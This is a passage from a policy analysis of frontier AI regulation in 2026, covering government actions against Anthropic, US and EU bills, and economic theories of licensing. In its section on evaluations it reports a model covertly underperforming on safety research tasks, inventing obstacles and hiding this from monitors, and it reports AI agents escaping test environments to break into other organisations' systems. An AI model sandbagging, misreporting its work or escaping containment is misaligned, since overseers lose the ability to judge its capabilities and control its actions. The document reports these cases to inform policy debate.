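Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon illustrates the worry. The company sought assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but the government refused any restrictions, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). In March the Defense Department labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" (Arab News, *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government ‘national security’ order*, 2026).

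The courts have since disagreed about the government's conduct. In August, a federal court in California found that one such designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). A month later, a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law.

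So when Commerce shut down the same company's best models, nobody outside the government could tell whether officials feared hackers or wanted to hurt a company they disliked. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* made this complaint within days and called the result the worst version of a licensing regime. The Center for American Progress concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

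The administration argues that the danger required immediate action. The order apparently followed a report from Amazon about a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. A senior official called the export controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us" in remarks to Politico reprinted by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Sacks called the problem serious but easy to resolve. If a model that can find thousands of software flaws has lost its safeguards, criminals could do great damage before an agency could write a rule.

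The events also count somewhat against the theory of a vendetta, because officials let Fable return in under three weeks and delayed Anthropic's main competitor too.

Security specialists doubted the danger, however, and nearly 80 of them signed an open letter asking the White House to lift the restrictions. R Street, a free-market think tank, quotes a researcher who reviewed Amazon's findings and thought its staff had only been "asking questions normal defenders would ask AI".

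The remedy didn't fit the stated problem very well either. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, American customers would have kept their access, and American criminals could have used the same jailbreak. Commerce presumably targeted foreigners because export law gave it power over exports, but it had no general power over unsafe models.

Amazon's role is awkward too, because it sells its own AI models, though it is also a large investor in Anthropic. R Street asks whether the government will have a "kill-switch" for every vulnerability, whoever reports it. If a company's complaint can take a rival's product off the market, the company can use complaints to limit competition, as hospitals can by objecting to a newcomer's application.

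Officials could act quickly without acting in secret if Congress let them stop a release immediately but required them to give a court their reasons within a few days. The order would expire unless the court was satisfied. The Center for American Progress proposes a similar temporary power to restrict a model, subject to compulsory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. Anthropic also accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process, according to Defensemirror.com's *Anthropic Calls U.S. Order to Suspend Access to Fable 5* (2026). Rasser adds that officials lack proportionate remedies. With such remedies, they might have ordered Anthropic to fix the flaw by a certain date while the rest of the service kept running.

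### The MONITOR Act

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, which would put release approval into law. He was already drafting limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance in March (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, *Sen. Schiff “drafting AI guardrails for autonomous weapons, domestic spying*, 2026). In his press release for the bill, carried by Targeted News Service, Schiff promises oversight of "the most advanced--and most dangerous" AI development.

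Under the MONITOR Act, a new regulator in the Commerce Department would oversee approvals for advanced models. Hashim and colleagues describe this as a full licensing regime that would in effect formalise the administration's present approach. The government would license private bodies, called independent verification organisations, to audit developers' safety measures, and would not test the models directly. The act would also leave stricter state laws in force. The FRONTIER Act would use independent verification organisations too, while the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies.

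The bill controls release rather than entry, because approval applies to a model and a company can start training without it. The two are hard to separate commercially, though, because a new company would have to raise money for a training run before knowing whether it could sell the model, and investors might prefer a developer that had already won approval for earlier models.

A statute would make refusals easier to challenge. Unless Congress provides otherwise, the Administrative Procedure Act lets a company ask a federal court to set aside an agency's refusal as arbitrary, and the agency must defend the decision with the reasons and evidence it had at the time.

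How much this protects an applicant would depend on the standard for approval. A regulator told to refuse any "unreasonable" risk could justify refusing almost any frontier model, and judges would probably defer to it on technical questions. If the law instead listed the tests a model had to pass, the regulator would have much less room for favouritism, but it might have to approve a dangerous model that passed them. Some discretion is therefore probably unavoidable, which makes written reasons more important.

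### Capture by industry and direction by politicians

Critics of licensing usually worry about regulatory capture. Something like it may have happened in May, when technology leaders reportedly telephoned the president and he dropped the broader order. The law firm Pillsbury also notes reports that the White House edited the final text in response to industry concerns. Such capture tends to benefit established companies as a group.

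On 12 June, by contrast, politicians used their power over an established company. Anthropic's wealth and its model, one of the best in the world, did not protect it. Political direction can change after an election or a quarrel, and it can target one incumbent but not another. A company can't easily plan for it, except by staying on good terms with whoever is in power. Over time this could also produce capture, if the companies closest to the president gained a say in how he treated the others.

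Protecting a regulator from one of these dangers can expose it to the other. An independent commission like the one ControlAI proposes would be harder for a president to direct, but its staff would depend on the companies for information and perhaps for their next jobs. A cabinet secretary can overrule officials who have grown too friendly with the industry, but can also tell them which companies to favour.

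The MONITOR Act would place its regulator in the Commerce Department, whose secretary, Howard Lutnick, reportedly issued the June directive against Anthropic. Outside verification would offer some protection against a secretary who wanted to block a model for political reasons, because the secretary would have to justify rejecting a favourable report. That protection would be much weaker if the department could keep the report secret or drop a verifier whose findings it disliked.

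## How rules on training, testing and release work

A company that is subject only to conduct rules can start training a frontier model without anyone's permission. Since 2025, legislators have written such rules with much the same elements: a published safety plan, tests for dangerous abilities, reports, outside checks and fines. The newest bills add a power to stop a model in an emergency.

### The laws and bills

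California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which includes the state's disclosure-statement rule, closely resembles it and takes effect in January 2027. SB 53 has also inspired a similar framework in Illinois. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) explains the reasoning behind the Californian law. Companies know the most about their models, so the law lets them design their own safety practices but requires them to disclose evidence that officials can check. Legislators can then use that evidence to decide what stricter rules to write.

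The EU's AI Act covers anyone who offers a general-purpose model in the EU. It imposes heavier duties for models with "systemic risk", which it presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. The duties have applied since August 2025. A year later, the European Commission gained the power to evaluate models, restrict their market access and fine providers, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026).

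In Congress, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, began in June with a broad draft, the Great American AI Act, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares with the state laws. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework yet proposed but thought that, as written, it would do more harm than good because it would override so many state laws. The FRONTIER Act followed in July and would still have barred states from adding their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reports. Trahan's revised version no longer overrides stronger state laws. It keeps the July bill's reliance on outside verifiers and its power to block dangerous models, but Obernolte has not formally backed it.

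Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released a draft of the SAFE AI Act on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. It is the only bipartisan bill of the three now before Congress, as Maloy is a Republican. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three.

### What developers publish

A safety framework is a company's written plan for managing catastrophic risk. The developer decides which abilities would make a model dangerous and how it will test for them, protect the model's weights and respond to an accident. It then publishes the plan and has to follow it. California's attorney general can sue a large developer that breaks its own framework, so promises that used to be voluntary become enforceable.

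SB 53 doesn't set a minimum level of safety. A company that promises only to consider delaying a risky model takes less legal risk than one that promises to delay it. Companies can also weaken their frameworks, as long as they publish the change and their reasons within 30 days.

The July text of the FRONTIER Act would require a new Commerce Department official to write minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days. Every framework would have to explain, for example, how the company decides whether to use a model internally. Such a rule can still let the company choose how much risk to accept, and Hashim and colleagues note that the revised bill contains no binding federal safety standards. Under the SAFE AI Act, by contrast, the government would set standards that the models themselves had to meet.

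Under the July text, the report developers publish at release would describe the model's capabilities, intended uses and restrictions, and summarise the company's risk assessments. The company could black out trade secrets and details that would help an attacker. A regulator can check the report against the framework and, after an accident, against what happened. Comparing reports from different companies will be harder because, as the Institute for Security and Technology points out, the methods for producing comparable reports don't exist yet.

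In the EU, some of this material goes to officials instead of the public. The Commission's code of practice is a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, and Anthropic and OpenAI have signed it. Signatories that develop the riskiest models agree to send the EU's AI Office a detailed report before release. The office can ask questions about the report, but the company doesn't have to wait for approval.

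### Tests and outside checks

To find out whether a model is dangerous, testers give it tasks that resemble steps in a real attack, such as breaking into a test computer network. They may switch off its safeguards first, since someone who stole the model could do the same. The developer compares the results with the thresholds in its framework and decides whether the model needs more protection. The regulator can use the results to question that decision.

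The AI Act requires developers to test models with systemic risk, including by trying to make them misbehave. SB 53 requires large developers to say how they assess their models and to summarise the results, but doesn't prescribe any test. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, OpenAI's proposed federal framework relies on things that nobody has yet developed, including methods for evaluating the most severe risks. A law that requires developers to test for catastrophic risk therefore requires something that experts can do only roughly.

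The July text would add two outside checks, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan. Auditors would check each year whether a company had followed its own framework. This would apply to developers that, over three years, had revenues above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. Developers with revenues above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in such spending would also need an independent verification organisation to judge whether their framework and safeguards were good enough. The verifier could see unredacted records at any time, and would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary if it found an imminent catastrophic risk.

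The verifier would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two honest verifiers could easily disagree. One might put great weight on new medicines while the other worried more about a small chance of an engineered pandemic, and neither could point to a measurement that settled the matter.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would give verifiers a reason to report problems. A verifier would lose its licence if models it had verified proved inadequately protected, unless it had identified the flaw and recommended a remedy that the developer failed to carry out. King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, prefers licensing verifiers to writing technical standards into law, because verifiers can change their methods as the technology changes. The bill therefore applies entry control to verifiers and lets any developer train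 a model.

Under the SAFE AI Act, government staff working inside AI companies would test models before the companies used them internally or released them. This avoids having to find good private verifiers, but the government would need to recruit the experts itself.

### Incident reports

Incident reports let officials investigate what went wrong, warn other developers who may have the same problem, and look for patterns across companies. How much officials learn depends heavily on what counts as an incident.

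California defines a reportable incident narrowly. Developers must report the theft of a model's weights, or a loss of control over a model, only if it results in death or bodily injury. They must also report harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model that deceives them to get round their controls in a way that shows a much greater catastrophic risk. The July text of the FRONTIER Act drops the requirement of death or injury for theft and loss of control. This seems clearly better, because a regulator wants to hear about stolen weights before the thief uses them.

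Deadlines for reporting incidents also vary. Developers in California normally have 15 days after discovering an incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Developers in New York will have 72 hours. The EU's code of practice calls for an initial report within two days of a serious disruption to critical infrastructure and within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach. Early reports will contain mistakes, but a copied model can spread worldwide in much less than 15 days.

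### Penalties and emergency orders

SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Josh You's estimate of Anthropic's computing costs in the third quarter of 2026 implies spending of about $1 million every 15 minutes. A fine of that size probably matters mostly for the bad publicity. The EU can fine a provider 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so its penalties grow with the company. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would allow up to $1 million a day for each ordinary violation and $10 million a day for defying an emergency order.

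SB 53 gives California no power to halt a model, while the European Commission can order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall one. American legislators became more interested in such powers after an AI system broke into another company's computers in July. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models.

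The FRONTIER Act's July text contains the most carefully designed version. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding in writing that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, and the Secretary would need a fresh finding to renew it. The Secretary would have to state the basis for each order and the conditions for ending it. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Congress would receive a copy of every order.

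Anthropic had no such procedure to rely on in June, when the Commerce Department's letter led it to shut down Fable and Mythos. The July text would make emergency orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. But officials could still cite another ground, such as export controls, so the bill might not have prevented the June shutdown.

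The Secretary's power is also broader than the word "imminent" suggests, because the bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending". A risk can be present for years without causing harm, so a Secretary could argue that any model able to help build a biological weapon meets the definition for as long as it exists.

### Choosing companies by size

Legislators also have to decide which developers the rules should cover. Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposed spending trigger is part of an approach called entity-based regulation, which selects companies by size and then regulates what they do.

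Critics of rules based on one model's training computation mainly argue that such rules miss other ways of making a model capable. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from September 2024, beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding but was almost certainly trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. It had learned to reason through a problem before answering, and such models do better with more time to reason. Training computation is also difficult to count. A developer may use one model to write training data for another, or restart a failed run from an earlier copy, and the law would have to specify whether those operations count.

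Rules for companies can also cover dangers that aren't tied to any one model, such as an employee sabotaging safety systems or selling secret training methods. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimated that five to ten American firms were building frontier systems, few enough for a regulator to know each one well.

A developer whose spending passes the limit takes on new duties but doesn't need permission to keep operating, so this is not a licence. A smaller newcomer can start without dealing with the regulator. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite finance and insurance as fields where the law already regulates companies this way. Banks and insurers usually need licences too, so a country could combine the two approaches, but it doesn't have to.

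The July text of the FRONTIER Act is only partly entity-based. Its spending tiers apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, so the law would not cover a company that spent $10 billion on AI if all its models were below that threshold. The new Commerce official could raise the thresholds but not lower them, although they would need to be lowered as training becomes more efficient.

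### Amodei's plan

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an outline for legislation at the end of November. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that developers should slow down, but he rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

Under the plan, a company would assess the risks each time it began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and would publicly disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test the models. Evaluators inside the company would have roughly the same access as employees, to check whether its safeguards worked as described. Anthropic has already begun working with such evaluators voluntarily.

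The government could also block a release, a training run or the internal use of a model that posed an unacceptable risk to the public, through a defined procedure meant to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. This is close to a training licence, except that a company could go ahead without waiting for approval unless the government objected. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) supports the power but expects officials to face disputed judgements, because nobody can yet measure these risks well.

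Amodei would also limit how quickly AI can help improve AI. After finishing a model with significantly greater capabilities, a developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later frontier models, and an agency could lengthen the wait. If a company finished such a model on 1 March and the wait was 60 days, its staff could test the model but couldn't have it write code or design experiments for its successor until 30 April. Older models could still do that work. The wait gives people time to find faults in a model before it helps build the next one.

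Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, estimates that such a rule would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. These middle estimates come from a very uncertain model and generously assume that the wait applies to every small improvement. Lifland thinks the idea is promising but would prefer a longer wait. Lifland would also rather limit the computing power that companies devote to AI research, and wants an immediate pause in that research while the United States seeks an international agreement.

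Anthropic has promised to try a 14-day wait of its own. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers this hopelessly short and compares it to a driver near a cliff in thick fog who slows from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour. Häggström supposes that six more generations of Claude would follow once AI began to improve itself, in which case the 14-day waits would total 12 weeks.

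It's also unclear how hard Anthropic will push for strict legislation. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) criticised a draft bill that the company was circulating among lawmakers in October. Hashim thought the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make dangerous releases legally harder to stop than they are today. The November outline is considerably tougher, but it isn't bill text.

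The table shows when the main duties would apply.

| Law or plan | Training | Internal use | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | No duty specific to a new run | The framework must cover it, and the state gets regular summaries | Public report |
| RAISE Act | Disclosure statement on file | Much as in California | Much as in California |
| EU AI Act | Notice to the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10^25 operations | Risk duties, whose reach lawyers dispute | Documentation, tests and a summary of the training data |
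| FRONTIER Act, July text | Emergency order can stop it | The framework must cover it; emergency order can stop it | Public report; emergency order can stop it |
| SAFE AI Act, draft | The regulator may limit how fast capabilities grow | Government tests first | Government tests and standards; the Secretary can block it |
| Amodei's plan | Risk assessment; the government can block it | Risk assessment and a 60 to 90 day wait before AI research; the government can block it | Outside tests; the government can block it |

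### What evaluations miss

Almost all these rules depend on whether someone can tell that a model is dangerous. In October METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, which means pursuing aims their developer did not intend. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training.

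That reassurance weakens as models improve. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. It had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, which made it think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A regulator who could read only the published report would have formed too favourable a view. This is good evidence for giving outside evaluators unredacted records, as the FRONTIER Act's July text would.

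*Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) describes a different problem, which OpenAI found in its own model, GPT-6 Astra. Staff had noticed the model abandoning solutions that worked and inventing obstacles. They gave it matched coding tasks, described either as safety research or as research to make AI more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items on the safety tasks and about 16% on the capability tasks, and it did not disclose that it was doing worse work on the safety tasks. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap. OpenAI linked the drop to the model's ethical doubts about the tasks but did not find the exact cause. Its monitoring systems mostly missed the behaviour.

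These were research tasks, so the result does not prove that models hide dangerous abilities when tested for them. But a capability test is reliable only if the model is trying. If a model can quietly do a third less work because of how a task is worded, a developer could wrongly conclude that it falls below a danger threshold.

Rule-makers can require a margin of safety, so that extra protection begins well before a test shows clear danger. They can also ask for comparisons like OpenAI's, in which testers change a task's description and see whether the score changes. Evaluators inside a company can watch how a model behaves in ordinary work, where it may act differently than in a test. None of these measures fills the gaps in the science, and government evaluators would start with the same imperfect methods as everyone else.

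A developer licence would not avoid the difficulty either, as far as it relied on tests of the company's current model.

### Harm before release

Rules that apply only once a model is released can come too late. Anthropic and OpenAI have both disclosed that AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) got out of test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. A report published at release could not have warned anyone, because the companies were still testing. The incidents might also have fallen outside California's narrow definition of a loss of control.

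In Europe, the incidents have started an argument about whether the AI Act applies to testing. The Act exempts research, testing and development on a model before its developer puts it on the market or into service. Some lawyers argue the exemption covers the tests in question, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they test and contain their models. In December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as early as that month.

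The text of the Act gives some support to each side. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and an outside party's computer system is part of the real world. But the drafters seem to have had planned field trials in mind, and the developers did not plan for their agents to escape. The Commission has a better argument in the duties for models with systemic risk, which require providers to assess and reduce risks that may arise from a model's development as well as from its sale or use. If the exemption overrides that duty for a model not yet on the market, the word "development" has very little effect.

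The American bills would apply earlier in a model's development. The July text of the FRONTIER Act covers internal use, and the SAFE AI Act would require government tests before internal use. The SAFE draft would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties and let the federal evaluation centre require meaningful human oversight of AI research. Hashim and colleagues think this oversight power could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. In her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Congresswoman Sara Jacobs cites models that "break out of test environments" as a reason for the bill.

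Testing before internal use would not have been enough, because a model can escape during the test. Developers also need rules on how to run tests safely, such as cutting the test computers off from the internet and having someone monitor the run who can stop it. Representative Suhas Subramanyam pressed for such rules in August (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). A test computer's internet connection, like the security of a model's weights, is fairly easy to inspect, so containment may be one of the better subjects for a conduct rule.

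Even the strictest bill, the SAFE AI Act, would delay most of its measures for 18 months. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but could halt a dangerous model only after learning about it. The evaluators most likely to notice one would not yet be working inside the companies.

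## Why limiting entry could make developers safer or less safe

Conduct rules leave the number of developers to the market, whereas a licence could reduce it. Economists have identified several ways in which having fewer companies might make an industry safer or more dangerous. Some of these arguments apply even if the licence is only a fitness test that any competent company can pass. Others apply only if the state also caps the number of companies. Those are harder to defend, because a cap keeps out careful companies as well as careless ones.

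### Screening out the worst sellers

Leland (1979), in *Quacks, Lemons and Licensing*, studied markets in which buyers can't judge quality. If patients can't tell good doctors from bad ones, they pay every doctor the same fee, which reflects average quality. The best doctors can earn more elsewhere, so they leave. Average quality then falls, and the fee falls with it.

The blog Healthcare Economist works through a simple example in which doctors' quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1. If only doctors below 0.6 stay in the market at the going fee, average quality is 0.3. A licence that excludes everyone below 0.2 raises the average to 0.4. Patients will then pay more, which brings back some of the better doctors.

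This improvement comes with a smaller supply of doctors. Licensing is most likely to be worthwhile if buyers care a lot about quality, would buy nearly as much at a higher price, and can get good quality cheaply. Leland also found that a profession that sets its own standard will probably set it too high. In a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, Metzger agreed that a minimum standard may or may not help, and showed that Leland's case for licensing can fail under different assumptions about suppliers' costs.

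Cox and Foster, also writing for the commission, counted more than 800 occupations licensed by at least one American state. They found that occupational licensing frequently raised prices and that many of the restrictions did not appear to improve quality.

Leland's argument only partly fits frontier AI. A business can judge much of a model's quality by trying it before paying. It can't easily see whether the developer protects the model's weights, and it has little reason to pay extra for that protection, because a theft would mostly harm other people. Leland's model doesn't include harm to outsiders. Leland thought voluntary certification would probably be better than licensing. Certification helps buyers who want quality, but a customer could knowingly choose a cheap, uncertified model and leave everyone else with the risk. The case for a compulsory test of AI developers therefore depends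 more on harm to third parties than on buyers' difficulty in judging quality.

### Companies that cannot pay for the harm

The state can let victims sue after an accident or regulate safety beforehand. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1983) argued that the choice should depend on who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, how likely it is to be sued, and what each system costs to run.

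For frontier AI, these considerations conflict. Developers know more about their models than officials do, which favours liability because it lets developers choose their own precautions. But no developer could pay for the damage from an engineered pandemic, and investigators might never discover which model had helped the attacker.

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed that people and companies take too little care when the harm they could cause exceeds their assets. A person with $30,000 treats an accident that causes $100,000 of damage exactly like one that causes $30,000, because either would take everything they have. Such people and companies also enter dangerous businesses too readily. Shavell's example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses.

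Suppose an AI developer worth $100 billion could cause a disaster costing $1 trillion, and a safety measure would cut the probability from 3% to 2%. The measure is worth $10 billion to society (1% of $1 trillion), but it saves the company only $1 billion in expected liability, because the company can't lose more than the $100 billion it's worth. If the measure costs $2 billion, the company will skip it.

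The problem is less severe under a negligence rule, which makes a company pay only if it failed to take proper care. If a court would count the $2 billion measure as proper care, the company will adopt it, because doing so removes its entire expected liability of $3 billion. This works only if the court knows what proper care is and the company expects the court to get it right. Even then, a company with few enough assets will still be negligent.

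Insurance doesn't fully solve the problem either. If the person with $30,000 buys cover for the full $100,000, seven-tenths of the premium pays for losses that would otherwise have fallen on somebody else, so many people will sensibly refuse to buy it. Those who do buy it take proper care only if the insurer can check their precautions. An insurer can verify that a nuclear plant has a safety device more easily than it can judge how well the operators are trained.

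In a later article, Shavell examined minimum requirements for assets and insurance, which the state can use as a fitness test that admits anyone with enough to lose. But a requirement high enough to cover the harms discussed in the AI debate would exclude everybody. A lower one would admit only the richest companies and would work much like a cap on the number of developers.

Shavell's argument is a good reason to act before harm occurs, but a regulator can do that without a licence by fining companies that skip a required test. A company can afford that fine even if it couldn't afford to pay for a disaster. A licence is most useful when a company has so little money, or hopes for such large gains, that no fine would deter it. In *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, Shavell (1984) concluded that neither liability nor regulation is always better, and that using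 both is generally best because regulators lack information and those who cause harm may escape paying for it.

### Giving companies more to lose

A valuable licence gives its holder a reason to be careful. If a licence brings in $100 million of profit a year and the company discounts future money at 10% a year, the licence is worth $100 million divided by 0.1, or $1 billion. If a safety shortcut creates a 5% chance of losing the licence, the expected loss is $50 million, and the company will refuse the shortcut if it saves less than that.

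Suppose the state then admits more competitors and profit falls to $20 million a year. The licence is now worth $200 million, so the same 5% chance of losing it deters only shortcuts worth up to $10 million.

Hellmann, Murdock and Stiglitz (2000), in *Liberalization, Moral Hazard in Banking, and Prudential Regulation*, developed this argument for banks. In their model, a bank can make a prudent investment or a gamble. The gamble has a lower average return, but the bank keeps the winnings if it succeeds, while depositors or their insurer bear much of the loss if it fails. At the end of each period the regulator closes any bank that can't repay its depositors. A bank will invest prudently as long as

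G − P ≤ (1 − θ) × δV

where G and P are this period's expected profits from gambling and from prudence, θ is the chance that the gamble succeeds, V is the value of the profits a prudent bank can expect, and δ discounts that value by one period. The left side is what the bank gains now by gambling. The right side is what it can expect to lose by being closed. Competition for deposits forces banks to pay savers more, which reduces V, and with enough competition every bank gambles.

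In support, Hellmann and colleagues cite a 1990 study by Michael Keeley, which linked reforms that increased competition among American banks to lower bank values and more bank failures in the 1980s. But the reforms of that period often also gave banks new ways to gamble, so lower profits may explain only part of the damage. Researchers have since looked for a similar link between airlines' profits and their accidents.

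Even in this model, limiting entry isn't the best remedy. A few protected banks can still outbid one another for deposits, so Hellmann and colleagues prefer a ceiling on the interest rates that banks pay. They also consider requiring banks to risk more of their own capital. That gives a bank more to lose today, but capital is expensive, so it also reduces future profits. If a bank values future profits highly enough, the second effect is larger, and a stricter requirement makes gambling more tempting. An expensive safety duty could similarly make an AI licence less valuable, though the harm it prevents directly might still justify it.

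Better inspection can deter shortcuts without high profits. In the example, a company with a $200 million licence would again refuse shortcuts worth up to $50 million if the chance of losing the licence rose from 5% to 25%. The public would have to pay some inspectors' salaries, but it would avoid the higher prices and fewer choices that come with a cap.

The argument also assumes that a company cares about profits many years away. If a developer expected its licence to bring in $100 million a year for only two years, because the technology was changing fast, the licence would be worth about $174 million. A 5% chance of losing it would deter only shortcuts worth less than $9 million. A company may value a shortcut at many billions if it believes that the first developer to build a much better AI will win most of the future market.

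### Fewer companies in the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models that kind of race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, because precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins, and its safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster.

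Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the teams don't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Each team chooses the level of safety that is best for itself, given what the others are doing.

If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the chance of disaster with n teams is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en. More teams mean more danger. Cutting precautions improves a team's odds of winning by the same amount however many rivals it has, but the team bears the extra risk of causing a disaster only if it wins, which is less likely when there are more teams.

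The table applies the model's formulas with enmity at 0.5. A team that drops all its precautions gains as much as the difference between the most and least capable teams when μ is 1, but only a sixth of that difference when μ is 6.

| What each team knows | μ | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| No team's capability | 1 | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 1 | 56% | 72% |
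| Every team's | 1 | 42% | 67% |
| No team's capability | 6 | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 6 | 2.1% | 0.5% |
| Every team's | 6 | 8.1% | 19% |

Extra teams usually increase the danger, but they reduce it when capability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own strength. In that case only weak teams take large risks, and with five teams the winner is less likely to be weak.

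The table also suggests that transparency can make developers less safe. With five teams and μ at 6, the chance of disaster rises from 0.5% to 19% when the teams learn one another's capabilities, because a leading team that sees a close rival cuts its precautions to stay ahead. Public reports on new AI models could have this effect. The model leaves out the benefit of such reports to a regulator, who can use them to enforce precautions.

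The model's main limit as a guide to licensing is that it has no regulator. If the state could make every team keep its safety level at 0.9 or above, the chance of disaster would be at most 10% with any number of teams. The model therefore supports capping the number of developers mainly where the state can count them but can't check what they do. Armstrong and colleagues also found that less enmity always reduces the risk, so agreements between developers could help without anyone leaving the race.

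Who is competing also matters. An American cap would remove American competitors but not Chinese ones, and the remaining American companies might be even less willing to lose to a Chinese company than to an American one.

### Why companies want entry controls

The arguments so far assume that the state designs entry controls to protect the public. Stigler (1971), in *The theory of economic regulation*, argued that an industry usually acquires its regulation, which the state runs mainly for the industry's benefit. He proposed that every industry or occupation with enough political power will try to control entry.

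Stigler explained why companies would rather have limits on entry than cash. At the time, the United States limited oil imports, which he said cost consumers at least $5 billion a year in higher prices. Refiners would have been equally happy with $2.5 billion in cash, but a cash subsidy attracts new refiners, who take a share of it. Barriers to entry let existing companies keep the gains.

Voters tolerate such policies because each of them loses little. Five billion dollars was about $25 for each American at the time, too little to make most people study oil policy. The refiners had millions at stake, and they could offer politicians votes and donations.

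Stigler thought the industry's power was limited because politicians also listen to outsiders, procedures are slow and expensive, and small companies have more influence in politics than in the market. For example, the smallest refiners received import quotas equal to 11.4% of the oil they used, and the percentage fell as refineries got larger. So a politically designed licence for AI developers wouldn't necessarily favour only the biggest.

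Stigler's data on state weight limits for trucks fitted his theory well, but his evidence on occupational licensing was weaker. He expected states to license large and urban occupations first. All the statistically significant estimates agreed with this, but more than half of his estimates were not significant, and he acknowledged that the results were not robust. He also found that people in licensed occupations worked less often for businesses, which have a reason to resist higher prices. Frontier developers sell to many large businesses, so they might face better organised opposition to licensing than barbers did.

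Peltzman (1976), in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation*, doubted that a regulator would serve just one group. A politician who has let an industry charge the monopoly price can gain support by lowering it slightly, because a small cut pleases consumers and barely reduces the industry's profits. Further cuts reduce profits more, and the politician stops when the next one would lose as much support as it gained. The price ends up between the competitive and the monopoly level. This is why producers usually get entry controls on favourable terms but do worse than a perfectly organised cartel.

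Peltzman's theory also implies that politicians gain least by regulating an industry with a few large competitors, because its price is already between the competitive and monopoly levels. Frontier AI roughly fits that description. The theory has failed in some cases. Peltzman admitted that he couldn't explain why federal regulators had, by 1974, let air fares closely follow the cost of each flight.

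Neither theory shows that every entry control does more harm than good. ProMarket's *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (2022) argues that regulation is worse than the problem it addresses in some cases but not all. For safety, the danger is that established companies will shape the entry test around what they already have, such as a large compliance department, whether or not it prevents accidents.

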